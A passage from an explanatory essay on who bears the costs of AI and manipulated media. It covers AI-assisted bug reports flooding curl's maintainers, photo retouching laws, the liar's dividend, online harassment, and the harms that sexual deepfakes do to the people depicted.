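AI has also produced a flood of messages that are much harder to filter. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A small team maintains it, and some members are paid through support contracts. Like many projects, curl used to run a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting security flaws. Stenberg (2025), who founded curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that its security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing each one usually involved several people and took anywhere from hours to days. Most reports didn't describe a real security problem.

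By then, people hoping for a reward were using chatbots to write plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg added a form on which people submitting reports had to declare any use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four had done so. He also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and tried public shaming, which helped a little. The project shut the bounty down on 1 February 2026.

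The bad reports did then dry up, but the end of the payments may not have been the reason. In March, curl went back to receiving reports through the website HackerOne and found that their quality had risen sharply. When someone on social media asked Stenberg what he had changed, he answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI tools had become good at finding real flaws. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, says that about 15% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, the same share as before AI or slightly more, and that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In an informal poll, more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend.

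Better reports increased the workload. By late May, more than one was arriving each day, four to five times the rate in 2024, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). He spent almost all his time checking claims, writing fixes and drafting public warnings. He was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. For a time in October, about ten reports arrived each day, according to his weekly report of 24 October 2026. Even at three hours each, that would be full-time work for about four people.

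Many people advised Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI, and he replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that this "cannot be done". All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and some of the flaws were real. Discarding a good report is worse than losing a good message to a spam filter, because it leaves a known weakness in software that almost everyone uses. So a person has to understand each report, and the reports tend to be hundreds of lines long.

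Unlike spam, these reports do a lot of good. Each of curl's users benefits slightly from safer software and only has to install updates. The burden falls on a handful of maintainers. Stenberg would like companies that use curl commercially to pay for support contracts, so that the project can employ more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change. He is a little jealous of projects that shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them got funding afterwards.

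Nobody has sent the project much money, so it has moved some of the burden elsewhere. It allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. Since 26 October it has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess and repair the flaws, while more serious ones stay private until they are repaired. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a weakness "at the expense of existing curl users". Handling minor flaws in public seems reasonable, because nearly exhausted maintainers are a security risk too, but it shifts some risk from the maintainers to users who mostly don't know they use curl.

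AI companies have begun to help find flaws, which is the part of the work that AI has already made easy. In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about. Many of the reports came with a suggested fix, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg says that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. Leaving would spare the maintainers some work, but other people, including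 attackers, could still run similar tools on curl's code.

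## Which harms of manipulated photographs did people learn to live with?

People adapted better to some harms of manipulated photographs than to others. Those who expect society to cope with AI images often point out that it coped with Photoshop, and newspapers and courts do still use photographs, though retouchers have altered them since the nineteenth century. Newspaper readers managed fairly well, with a lot of help from editors. Viewers of retouched bodies got a warning label, which doesn't seem to work. It is hard to find any improvement for women whose faces somebody pasted onto naked bodies.

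### Why readers look at the source of a picture

Altering a photograph once took considerable skill with a scalpel or an airbrush. After Stalin had his former police chief Nikolai Yezhov shot in 1940, a retoucher removed Yezhov from a picture of the two men walking beside a canal. Computers made such changes much faster. For its February 1982 cover, National Geographic moved two of the pyramids at Giza closer together to fit a wide photograph on an upright page. In 1985 the magazine Whole Earth Review announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything". In 1994 TIME and Newsweek both put the police photograph of O. J. Simpson, the former football star charged with murder, on their covers, but TIME darkened it. Anyone at a newsstand could compare the two, and critics accused TIME of making a black defendant look more sinister.

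Photographs remained usable as evidence, partly because the news trade policed itself. In 2003 the Los Angeles Times printed a picture of a British soldier and Iraqi civilians that its photographer, Brian Walski, had made by combining two shots. Someone at another newspaper noticed that some of the civilians appeared twice, and the Los Angeles Times fired Walski. Readers could reasonably conclude that a photographer for a big newspaper had a lot to lose by faking a picture.

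Relying on the source makes sense when fakes are good. If a fake looks exactly like a real photograph, studying the picture doesn't change the odds that it is genuine, which depend on where it came from. Suppose one picture in 10,000 from a news agency is fake, compared with one in five from anonymous accounts. A flawless picture from an anonymous account still has a one-in-five chance of being fake. This change in norms puts little burden on readers, since the agency pays for the checking. It is harder on someone with no reputation who has taken a real photograph, much as spam filters are hard on a small firm with its own mail server.

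The evidence that readers adapted to manipulated photographs is weaker than some accounts suggest. The famous cases are the ones somebody caught, and they show editors adapting more than the public. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 90% of Americans said that altered pictures and videos cause confusion. Fakes have since become much more common. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examines, according to its report *What's the harm?* (2026). Fact-checkers choose what to examine, so this isn't the share of all pictures online, and many fakes do no damage. But readers who see most pictures in a social media feed, separated from whoever took them, have lost much of what they once used to judge whether a picture was real.

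### Telling viewers that a body isn't real

A retouched fashion photograph can hurt a viewer who knows it is retouched, because she compares her own body with one that nobody has and feels worse. Rodgers and Laveway (2021), in *Retouchée au Féminin*, describe this comparison as largely automatic. This is a problem for labels that disclose retouching, because the viewer has to correct by conscious effort a comparison she has already made without thinking.

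Experiments on labels typically show women pictures of thin models, with or without a notice that the picture was altered, and then ask how they feel about their own bodies. McComb and Mills (2020) reviewed 15 such experiments in *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* and concluded that labels were ineffective overall. In 11 of the 15, labels did not reduce body dissatisfaction, according to YFile, York University's news site.

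In experiments, warning labels on retouched photographs didn't help most viewers and harmed some of the people they were meant to protect. The labels increased dissatisfaction among women who were already unhappy with their bodies and had accepted thinness as an ideal. Labels that specified what the retoucher had changed did the same to women who often compared themselves with others, perhaps because such a label draws their attention to those changes. Women who already restricted their eating ate fewer calories after seeing a model with a warning label than after seeing her without one. These experiments measured immediate reactions, mostly in young women, and can't show what years of labelling would do.

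Labels on AI images may not do better. *Filtering Trust*, a 2026 experiment, found that telling viewers about AI's role in making a picture lowered their trust in the technology but didn't prevent the harm to their body image.

Three countries passed labelling laws anyway. Israel's came into force in January 2013. It requires a notice covering at least 7% of any advertisement that shows a digitally slimmed body, and it bars models with a body-mass index below 18.5, but it set no penalties. Gutreich (2017), in *Implementation and Enforcement of the Law for Restricting Weight*, asked ministries on behalf of the Israeli parliament who was enforcing the law. The economy ministry said it had appointed nobody and that the job belonged elsewhere, the welfare ministry said the job was the economy ministry's, and the health ministry said the matter was commercial. Students who checked the catalogues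 and websites of dozens of companies found no notice that met the law's requirements. In February 2022 a ministerial committee approved a bill to add fines of up to hundreds of thousands of shekels, as Swissa (2022) reported in *Israel's 'Photoshop law' declares war on 'silent plague of eating disorders'*.

France's law, which took effect in 2017, set a fine of €37,500 or up to 30% of what the advertisement cost. Rodgers and Laveway examined one 2021 issue of each of six French magazines. The label "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) appeared on just over 30% of advertisements showing only women, 20% of those showing both sexes and none of those showing only men. The sample was small, and some of the unlabelled pictures may not have been retouched. But the authorities had recorded no violations, and the law provided no resources for finding them.

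Norway's law of July 2022 goes further, covering changes to skin as well as body shape and size. The Norwegian Consumer Authority says the law aims both to reduce retouching of bodies in advertisements and to make viewers aware of it. Discouraging retouching is a better idea than relying on awareness, because an advertiser who dislikes the label can avoid it by not retouching the model, but the law needs enforcement. Seven months after it took effect, CORQ's *Norwegian law says edited adverts must be flagged* reported very little change among influencers. The trade publication Kom24 later reported that the authorities had carried out two inspections in just over three years and punished nobody. The regulator maintains that the rules deter people anyway.

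Kom24 also reports that the labelling duty doesn't cover people generated by AI, so an advertiser must disclose slimming a real woman's waist but not generating a woman with an impossible one. Generated models are also cheap. Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) quotes an expert saying that an AI influencer can sell a drink in Brazil tonight and a T-shirt in Tokyo tomorrow. TikTok encourages creators to label such material and Meta lets them, but unlabelled pictures still appear.

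Rodgers and Laveway object that these laws rely on individuals to change how they respond to images, when lawmakers could have required changes to the images. An online experiment with 195 Israeli women, *The effect of exposure to thin models and digital modification disclaimers*, gives some support for changing the images. Advertisements with an average-sized model were indirectly linked to greater satisfaction with body size than ones with a thin model. If advertisers are right that thinness sells, using average-sized models would cost them more than printing a two-word label.

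### Faces on other people's bodies

In 1862, photographs circulated in Rome that appeared to show Maria Sophia, the exiled queen of Naples, naked. The makers had mounted her head on another woman's body. By the 1990s, hobbyists were using Photoshop to do the same to actresses and sharing the results online.

Viewers did stop believing such pictures to some extent, which counts as progress for the women in them. Many of the websites openly advertised their pictures as fakes. But the hobby continued, because its audience had never needed to believe the pictures were real. The actress Scarlett Johansson told The Washington Post in 2018, when AI versions had begun to appear, that she thought the fakes affected her less than they would other people, because viewers assumed it wasn't really her. She still found them demeaning, and she considered trying to protect herself from them a lost cause.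 This is one woman's account, and few people are famous enough for strangers to assume that a nude picture of them is fake.

Most women were spared the older sexual composites because a convincing one took talent and several hours, which few people would spend on a classmate. Whoever targeted Tarran Frost, an Australian teenager, managed only a crude fake. The new nudifier apps require no skill. Society survived the older composites, but that is weak evidence of how it will handle sexual deepfakes, because most people never had to adapt to the composites.

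### What general doubt costs, and whom

General doubt also helps liars, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments, with 15,287 American adults in total, to test whether it exists.

Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants read a transcript and others watched the video. Some participants then saw an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake, while others saw no response. One version suggested that nobody can know what is true any more. Another blamed political opponents, to rally the politician's supporters. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

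Both lies worked against a written report. The appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.19 standard deviations in the first experiment, in February 2021, and by 0.24 when the experiment was repeated in November 2022. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. These are moderate effects for political psychology. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants who read the transcript and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a lie.

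The appeal to uncertainty failed against video in both experiments. Blaming opponents over a video failed in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in 2022. Schiff and colleagues can't say why the result changed. The 2022 experiment was just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was stronger, and it recruited participants through a different company. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%. The wording differed between the two formats as well. Politicians in the video condition alleged that someone had made a deepfake, which may be harder to believe than a plain statement that a story is untrue.

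The results are less alarming than the name "liar's dividend" suggests. Politicians gained more from claiming fakery than from silence or an apology, but the experiments establish only that it was at least as effective as an ordinary denial. It didn't generally reduce trust in the media, and fact-checking could eliminate the gain. The reassuring result about video is becoming dated, however, because in 2022 most people had good reason to think that realistic video was difficult to fake. That is no longer so, and politicians have noticed. After riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the unrest. As Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, he didn't identify which images he meant, which cast doubt on the genuine recordings too.

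The experiments also measured only what the liar gains. Other people can bear the loss, and Schiff and colleagues give several examples from before AI images were common. Spain's foreign minister spoke of "fake photos" when asked about pictures of police violence in Catalonia in 2017. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". People whom the police had beaten, or who had described abuses to Amnesty, then had to prove again that these things had happened. If denials work as well against a survivor's account as they did against a written report of a politician's gaffe, witnesses who have only their testimony may be especially vulnerable.

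Having a recording doesn't necessarily spare people this work. In 2023 the family of Walter Huang, who had died when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot on, wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on how safely the cars could drive themselves. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk was often the subject of deepfakes and could not confirm the statements, though he had made one of them on stage at a conference. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered him to testify. The family had lawyers to contest the argument, and an audience had seen Musk make the conference statement.

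Someone who films soldiers from a window often has no other witness, and depends on journalists and volunteer investigators to establish where and when the footage was filmed. According to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), such investigators report that AI fakes, shrinking access to footage and rising costs are making this harder. A woman who has recorded her husband's threats on her phone is in a similar position if he claims in court that she cloned his voice. The court can't ignore the objection, because it will sometimes be true. She may then need an expert, the original file and the phone, which he may have broken. Fact-checkers will probably examine a politician's false denial, but her dispute is private, and she would have to find and pay for the expert herself.

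## What happened when targets of online harassment were told to cope?

For years, police officers, platforms and onlookers told people who faced online harassment to ignore it, block the harasser, log off or grow a thicker skin. That advice is reasonable for an insult from a stranger, but it did little for people who faced threats, stalking or stolen nude pictures, and some who followed it lost work or a public role. Platforms and lawmakers eventually took on some of the burden, mostly after targets had complained in public for years.

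### When a target can't ignore it

Art historian Kara Jefts's ex-boyfriend posted nude pictures of her online and falsely claimed that she had a sexually transmitted disease. He emailed the pictures to her mother and grandmother, and sent Jefts thousands of emails threatening rape and death. Jefts took copies to the police in three New York counties. Officers told her that images could not hurt her and that she should "just ignore it", then sent her to another police force (Citron, 2023, *The Continued (In)visibility of Cyber Gender Abuse*).

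A target who ignores or blocks a harasser may stop seeing his messages, but he can still spread material about her to other people. The pictures of Jefts came up when people searched for her name, so she had to explain them to employers, friends and dates. Blocking doesn't always stop direct messages either. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2023, a stranger had sent a woman hundreds of frightening messages over two years. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept finding ways to contact her.

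Logging off is more effective, but targets give up more by doing it. When the journalist Amanda Hess received graphic threats on Twitter, local police told her she could avoid them by not using the site. In 2022 the Biden administration chose Nina Jankowicz to lead a new board on disinformation. Strangers threatened to kill her, and someone put her face into a pornographic video. She was nine months pregnant, and a security consultant advised her not to go to coffee shops or buy petrol alone. She resigned when the administration closed the board, and her former employer gave her no support.

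Citron is a law professor who campaigns for victims, and these are cases in which institutions failed, so they can't show how often that happens. *Online Harassment 2017* (Duggan, 2017) gives a broader picture, based on a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 American adults. Of those who had experienced online harassment, 61% had ignored the latest incident, and 69% of these people said that ignoring it made things better. The other 39% had taken some action, and 74% of them said it helped. About half of this group had confronted the harasser online, and about half had blocked or unfriended them. Only 22% of the group had reported the harasser to the website, which is about 9% of all targets.

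Ignoring harassment therefore seems to work almost as well as responding to it. But 71% of the most recent incidents involved nothing worse than name-calling or an attempt to embarrass someone, so most of the people who were satisfied with the result had probably experienced only mild harassment. Ignoring it may also have become less effective, since 82% of those who tried it in Pew's 2014 survey said it helped.

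### The comparison with work and marriage

In *Law's expressive value in combating cyber gender harassment* (2009), Citron argues that society has given women this advice before. She points out that before the 1970s, sexual harassment at work didn't even have a name. Many people saw it as harmless flirting, and employers told women who couldn't bear it to change supervisors or find another job. Women whose husbands beat them also had to adapt, because police were reluctant to arrest the men. The police regarded the home as sacred and thought arrests would break up marriages.

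Responsibility for the harm shifted. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and other advocates argued that harassment changed women's working conditions and was therefore sex discrimination under an existing civil rights law. American courts accepted this argument in the late 1970s and early 1980s. An employer that ignored a complaint could then lose a lawsuit, so it had a reason to discipline the harasser instead of moving the woman. During the same period, advocates, courts and policymakers began to persuade the police that domestic violence was their responsibility.

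Citron developed the comparison in the 2014 book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace*. *Addressing Cyber Harassment* (2015), a summary of the book, reports that when Citron began writing about online abuse in 2007, people told victims to toughen up or go offline. Some commentators called the harassers juvenile pranksters. Others said that women who benefited from the internet had accepted its "Wild West" norms.

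The comparison explains the dismissive attitudes well, but it is less helpful about remedies. An employer knows who its staff are and can sack them. In Pew's 2017 survey, 54% of targets said the latest incident involved a stranger or someone whose real identity they didn't know. A platform can ban an account, but the account's owner may open another. Lawsuits were also a much smaller risk for platforms than for employers. American courts interpreted Section 230, a 1996 law, so broadly that it protected even websites that asked users to post nude pictures of other people without their consent.

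### Who gets harassed, and how badly

Pew repeated its survey in September 2020 with 10,093 adults. It recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which avoids the common problem in abuse research of victims being more willing to take part. The table shows the share of American adults who said they had ever experienced each kind of harassment online. "Severe" means physical threats, stalking, sexual harassment or sustained harassment.

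| | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harassment | 35% | 41% | 41% |
| Severe harassment | 15% | 18% | 25% |
| Sexual harassment, women | 6% | 8% | 16% |
| Sexual harassment, men | 4% | 4% | 5% |

These shares could rise simply because people have spent more years online. Better evidence that abuse got worse is that the most recent incident involved severe behaviour for 34% of targets in 2020, up from 24% in 2017. The increase in sexual harassment of women is harder to interpret because the #MeToo movement, which encouraged women to speak about sexual harassment, spread between the two surveys. Some women may have begun to use the term for things they had previously put up with. Vogels (2021) says in *The State of Online Harassment* that the data can't explain the increase.

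Men and women had experienced severe harassment about equally often, but the kinds differed. Men were more likely to have been physically threatened (16% against 11%), and women were more likely to have been stalked (13% against 9%). A third of women under 35 had been sexually harassed online. Among people who had ever been targets, 34% of women found the latest incident very or extremely upsetting, compared with 14% of men. Severe harassment was more common among lesbian, gay and bisexual adults (51%) than among straight adults (23%).

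A newer survey, Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026), suggests the problem is still growing. It reports that 27% of 10,000 American women had experienced online abuse, up from nearly a quarter a year earlier. This result deserves less weight than Pew's because Incogni sells a service that removes people's details from the web, so it benefits if women worry about abuse. Its figure is also lower than the 38% of women who reported harassment to Pew in 2020, so the two surveys probably measured different things.

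### What people stop doing

Harassment also affects people who only witness it. In Pew's 2017 survey, 27% of all adults had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed, and 13% had stopped using an online service. Among women aged 18 to 29, 45% had held back from posting. Data & Society's *Online Harassment 2016* (2016) found a similar pattern among American internet users, with 41% of women aged 15 to 29 censoring themselves to avoid possible harassment, compared with 33% of men of the same age and 24% of older users. Insults that people decided not to post are no loss, and they may account for some of this self-censorship, but they are unlikely to explain the higher rate among young women.

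The best-documented withdrawals are larger. Anita Sarkeesian, a critic who was raising money for a series about sexism in video games, received rape and death threats. In 2014 she cancelled a talk at Utah State University after someone threatened a mass shooting there. Brianna Wu, who founded a games company, received more than 180 death threats and left home with her husband. Holly Jacobs was studying for a doctorate when nude pictures she had shared with a boyfriend appeared on more than 300 websites. The sites ignored most of her removal requests, and she eventually changed her name.

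These women were prominent enough, or spoke out enough, for others to record what they gave up. Someone who decides against standing for the local council after reading the messages that women councillors receive will not appear in any election statistics. Wu later ran for Congress, so withdrawal isn't inevitable, but she had already lost a good deal by then.

Most of the effort is routine. The British researcher Fiona Vera-Gray uses the term *safety work* for the things women regularly do to avoid abuse, often without thinking of them as work. On the street, this might mean taking a longer route home. Online, it might mean checking who can see a photograph, waiting to name a café until after leaving it, or rewriting an opinion to give strangers less to attack. Pew found that 28% of adults had set up or adjusted their privacy settings after seeing others harassed.

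Each precaution may take only a minute, but nobody can tell how many are enough. If a woman takes them and nothing happens, they may have worked or been unnecessary. If something does happen, people ask why she wasn't more careful.

### Telling teenagers not to send nudes

Teenagers are similarly told never to send nude pictures. The Nation's *When Teens Send Nudes* describes public-service advertisements from the mid- to late 2000s that blamed girls' low self-esteem for the pictures they shared. It also mentions a 2014 study in which only half of the campaigns surveyed included any message against forwarding such pictures, although forwarding is what makes a private picture public.

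In October 2026 researchers warned that telling teenagers not to send nudes doesn't work and can deepen shame, according to Outrage Magazine's *Simply telling teenagers ‘just don’t send nudes’ does not work*. Sharing pictures can be part of young people's relationships, and a blanket warning can shift responsibility from the person who violated consent to the victim. Setty and Hunt, in *A legacy of fear-based messaging*, make a similar case by comparing these lessons with "Just Say No", the 1980s American anti-drugs slogan, which had minimal impact.

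Young people in a study described on the academic news site The Conversation said that pupils mostly ignored lessons about sending pictures. Max, who was 12, remembered one as "just basically saying" not to send them. These accounts show that the lessons bored people, but not whether pupils who sat through them sent fewer pictures.

The concern about shame is convincing even without such a test. A girl who has been taught that sending the picture was her mistake will be slower to tell an adult when a boy forwards it or threatens to. A researcher quoted in The Star's *Many teens face strong peer pressure to share sexual images, study finds* (2026) wants adults to stress that it isn't the teenager's fault and that getting help is important. In Florida Atlantic University's *Study Finds Teen ‘Sexting’ Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks*, the criminologist Sameer Hinduja wants schools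 to teach consent and boundaries, which would at least address the person who forwards the picture.

AI has also made the old advice not to take nude pictures incomplete, because a nudifier can make a fake one from a clothed photograph. To be safe, a girl would have to keep every photograph of herself offline, and some teenagers already share less. According to Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, many who worry about deepfakes have made their accounts private or post fewer photographs, and nearly one in ten has deleted an account.

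### The case for leaving some of it to targets

A lot of online abuse is mild, and it would be silly to involve moderators or the police in every insult. Of the people whose experiences met Pew's definition of harassment in 2017, 37% didn't think of the latest incident as harassment and another 27% weren't sure. Some of those incidents were serious, since 28% of people whose latest incident was severe didn't call it harassment either. Still, many people evidently shrug off a rude message without much trouble and may not want anybody to intervene.

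Blocking is also quick and needs nobody's permission, while a complaint to a platform may achieve nothing. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims of intimate-image abuse and found that platforms' reporting systems were hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such experiences are, but a target who has just discovered the pictures has little choice but to act before the systems improve.

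Giving people safety tools lets a company blame them for not using the tools. When a tester of Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual-reality platform, complained that a stranger had groped her avatar, Meta faulted her for not using its safety features. Meta later introduced a boundary that stops other players from touching an avatar, though it doesn't stop verbal abuse. This is a better tool, particularly if it is on by default, because the target doesn't have to react in the middle of an assault.

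Rules against harassment have drawbacks too, and harassers can exploit them. Sarkeesian's attackers sent the fundraising site Kickstarter hundreds of false reports accusing her of fraud. They also reported her Twitter and Facebook profiles as hate speech, spam and terrorism, hoping to get them shut down. If those companies had removed accounts as soon as enough people complained, rules meant to protect her would have let her attackers silence her.

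Criminal law can make the opposite mistake and punish someone who didn't realise how frightening his words were. In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence. The Court feared that a lower standard would also deter lawful speech. Citron objects that the Court ignored the speech that victims give up out of fear. Both effects are real. The ruling protects some clumsy speakers but also lets some stalkers go free, which harms their victims.

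How people weigh safety against free speech online depends partly on their own circumstances. In a 2017 Pew survey, 63% of women but only 43% of men said it was more important for people to feel welcome and safe online than to speak their minds freely.

### Did attitudes or rules change first?

At Twitter, public anger over online abuse came before the rules against it. In 2009 the company refused to act on threats and harassment, according to Citron, who was advising it, and would deal only with spam, copyright violations and impersonation. Gamergate, a campaign of abuse against Wu, Sarkeesian and other women in the games industry, began in 2014. After the bad press that followed, and under a new chief executive, Twitter banned stalking, threats and intimate pictures posted without consent. Citron had hoped in 2009 that law would lead the way, and that the public would learn to take online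 abuse seriously once courts treated it as discrimination.

State legislatures acted at about the same time. In 2005, New Jersey was the only state that banned disclosing nude pictures of people without their consent. By 2015, 25 states did, and by 2023, 48 did. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which Jacobs founded after her own experience, deserves much of the credit, so a victim again did part of the work of changing the rules.

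Pew first polled Americans about online harassment in 2014, too late to show what they thought before most of this harassment happened. By 2017, 79% believed that online services had a responsibility to step in. Pew Research Center (2018) also described a scenario in which strangers turn on a man online. In that scenario, 72% of Americans said he was experiencing harassment once he began to receive unkind messages, and 85% said so once the strangers posted his personal information. Yet 56% thought that many people took offensive content online too seriously. Public attitudes had not settled, and concern may have eased later, since the share who called online harassment a major problem fell from 62% in 2017 to 55% in 2020.

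Severe harassment became more common while states were passing these laws and platforms were tightening their rules, though it might have grown faster without those changes. In a 2017 survey cited by Citron, 159 of 3,044 adults admitted sharing someone's sexual picture without permission, and most of the 159 said they wouldn't have done it if they had known they could face criminal consequences. What people say would have stopped them isn't very reliable evidence, but it is plausible that some would have hesitated.

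But a law can't deter unless someone enforces it, and the police rarely did. They also heard about few of the offences. Citron cites research in which 75% of victims of intimate-image abuse had not tried to contact the police. Some were ashamed or didn't know what to do, and 29% thought reporting would change nothing, which was reasonable given what officers in three counties told Jefts.

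## What do sexual deepfakes cost the people depicted, and who does the work of repair?

Some of the people depicted in sexual deepfakes suffer lasting distress, and others lose schooling or a career. Those depicted also do much of the work of getting the pictures taken down. New laws shift part of that work to platforms, app makers and the police, but most of these duties are only months old.

### How many people, and who?

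In mid-2023, researchers from Google and RMIT University surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, with samples matched to each population by age, gender and region. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, report that 8.0% said someone had digitally altered a picture, without their permission, to show them nude or in a sexual way. That question covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. For deepfakes, they cite a figure of 1.2% from an earlier paper. Bengio and colleagues give 2.2% for a ten-country survey of about the same size, but that figure may also include people whose deepfakes somebody shared or threatened to share. Even the lowest figure, 1.2%, would be 600,000 people in a country with 50 million adults.

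The true share is probably higher now. The survey covered only what had happened to adults since they turned 18, which excluded schoolgirls like the one in Thibodaux, and people could not report deepfakes they didn't know about. It was also conducted early in the spread of nudifier apps. *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (McGlynn and Toparlak, 2024) describes how their use soared during 2023. By May 2024, one of these apps, ClothOff, had more than half a million subscribers.

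More men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) told Umbach and colleagues that someone had made an altered sexual picture of them. But campaigners and journalists often say that 98% of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99% of those target women. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, attributes the 98% to a 2023 survey of online videos by the technology blog Security Hero. Both percentages are shares of videos, so they don't measure what share of people become victims.

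Women's share of deepfake videos can be very different from their share of the people depicted. Suppose a website holds 990 videos of ten actresses and one video each of ten men. Women appear in 99% of the videos but make up only half of the people depicted. The count also misses fakes that pupils share in group chats. Counts of tools need the same caution. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable AI models for generating pictures of particular people. The researchers closely examined more than 2,000 of these models and found that 96% targeted women, some of them Instagram users without many followers.

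The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Strangers who make sexual deepfakes for an audience overwhelmingly choose women. The men in the survey may have been reporting other experiences, including blackmail and pranks. One Australian man described his experience of image-based abuse as "army boys who were having a laugh". The share of victims who are women is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that women are hurt more is stronger.

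### What it does to them

Most studies of victims count real and fake pictures together. Umbach and colleagues asked 3,189 people who had experienced image-based sexual abuse about their most significant experience, and 61.4% reported at least one kind of harm. The most common was harm to mental health, at 33.4%. Women were 1.7 times as likely as men to report it, and twice as likely to say that the same person had also abused them in other ways. Almost half of the perpetrators were current or former partners, so the picture was often part of a longer history of abuse.

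Some people were not much affected. The questionnaire had no option for "no impact", but about three-quarters of the 274 people who explained an answer of "other" said the experience had affected them little or not at all. Several said this was because the images had never been shared. An earlier survey of 957 victims found a similar split, with 61% reporting negative feelings and 39% neutral or positive ones.

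Interviews give a better idea of the serious cases. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a study based on interviews with 75 people, which found not only immediate distress but also isolation, broken social lives and a sense of existential threat. People who agree to a long interview may have suffered more than most, but an average across all victims would hide what happened to them.

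Some effects are also specific to deepfakes. Anna-Lisa Barrett, who studied deepfakes for a master's thesis at the University of Guelph, told the Canadian news site Capital Current that many students couldn't look at themselves in the mirror because they saw the porn actor whose body appeared in the deepfake. Others avoided social activities because they assumed that everyone they met had seen the picture. A victim quoted by McGlynn and Toparlak could no longer enjoy holiday or family photographs that someone might use to make a deepfake, because an original now felt like "the picture of an assault".

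Suicide is a serious risk for victims, and counsellors should ask about it, but the statistic people usually quote is hard to interpret. The media personality Paris Hilton (2026), in *Taking down my deepfakes isn't enough*, writes that 51% of victims of nonconsensual intimate imagery have contemplated suicide. She names no study, so readers can't tell whom the researchers asked or how they found them. Her wording also covers real pictures, so the figure isn't specific to deepfakes. It seems too high for victims in general, because in Umbach and colleagues' much broader sample only a third reported any harm to their mental health. It could still be accurate for people who seek help. The journalist Nicholas Kristof wrote that most of the survivors he had talked to had contemplated suicide, and people who talk to a columnist are likely to be among the worst affected.

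The loss of a career is easier to miss. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, quotes a New York Times article by Coralie Kraft about a woman who was considering becoming a teacher. Fake explicit images of her were openly accessible online, and she imagined having to explain them to future employers or a school board. She decided not to take the certification exam, which was also a loss for a school if the job would have suited her.

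In another case from the note, girls at a New Jersey high school never saw the pictures that boys had made of them. They knew only that the pictures existed, and one mother wondered how and when the images would surface. Some classmates deleted their social-media accounts.

### Finding, reporting, waiting and finding again

In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody and made no report, while 38.8% had reported the abuse to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine. The most common response was to confront the perpetrator. For every action the survey listed, more of those who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful. Many people therefore put in effort and got little for it, though this doesn't prove that reporting is pointless, because people may take action mainly in the worst cases, which are hardest to fix.

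A victim who hears about a deepfake from a friend may not know which sites have it, and first has to search for sexual images of herself. She then has to report the material separately on each platform, which takes time and can traumatise her again, as *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) points out.

Next, the person depicted has to fill in a form. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* is a typical example. It requires a signature, enough information to locate the content, such as exact web addresses, a good-faith statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. A platform needs these to find the image and recognise obvious hoaxes, but a woman may be reluctant to give her name and contact details to the people running a site that hosts fake nudes of her. Describing what happened is also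 hard. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) mentions an experiment in which volunteers tried to report this kind of abuse. They ran into obstacles and felt blank-page anxiety about what to write, even though they were only pretending to be victims.

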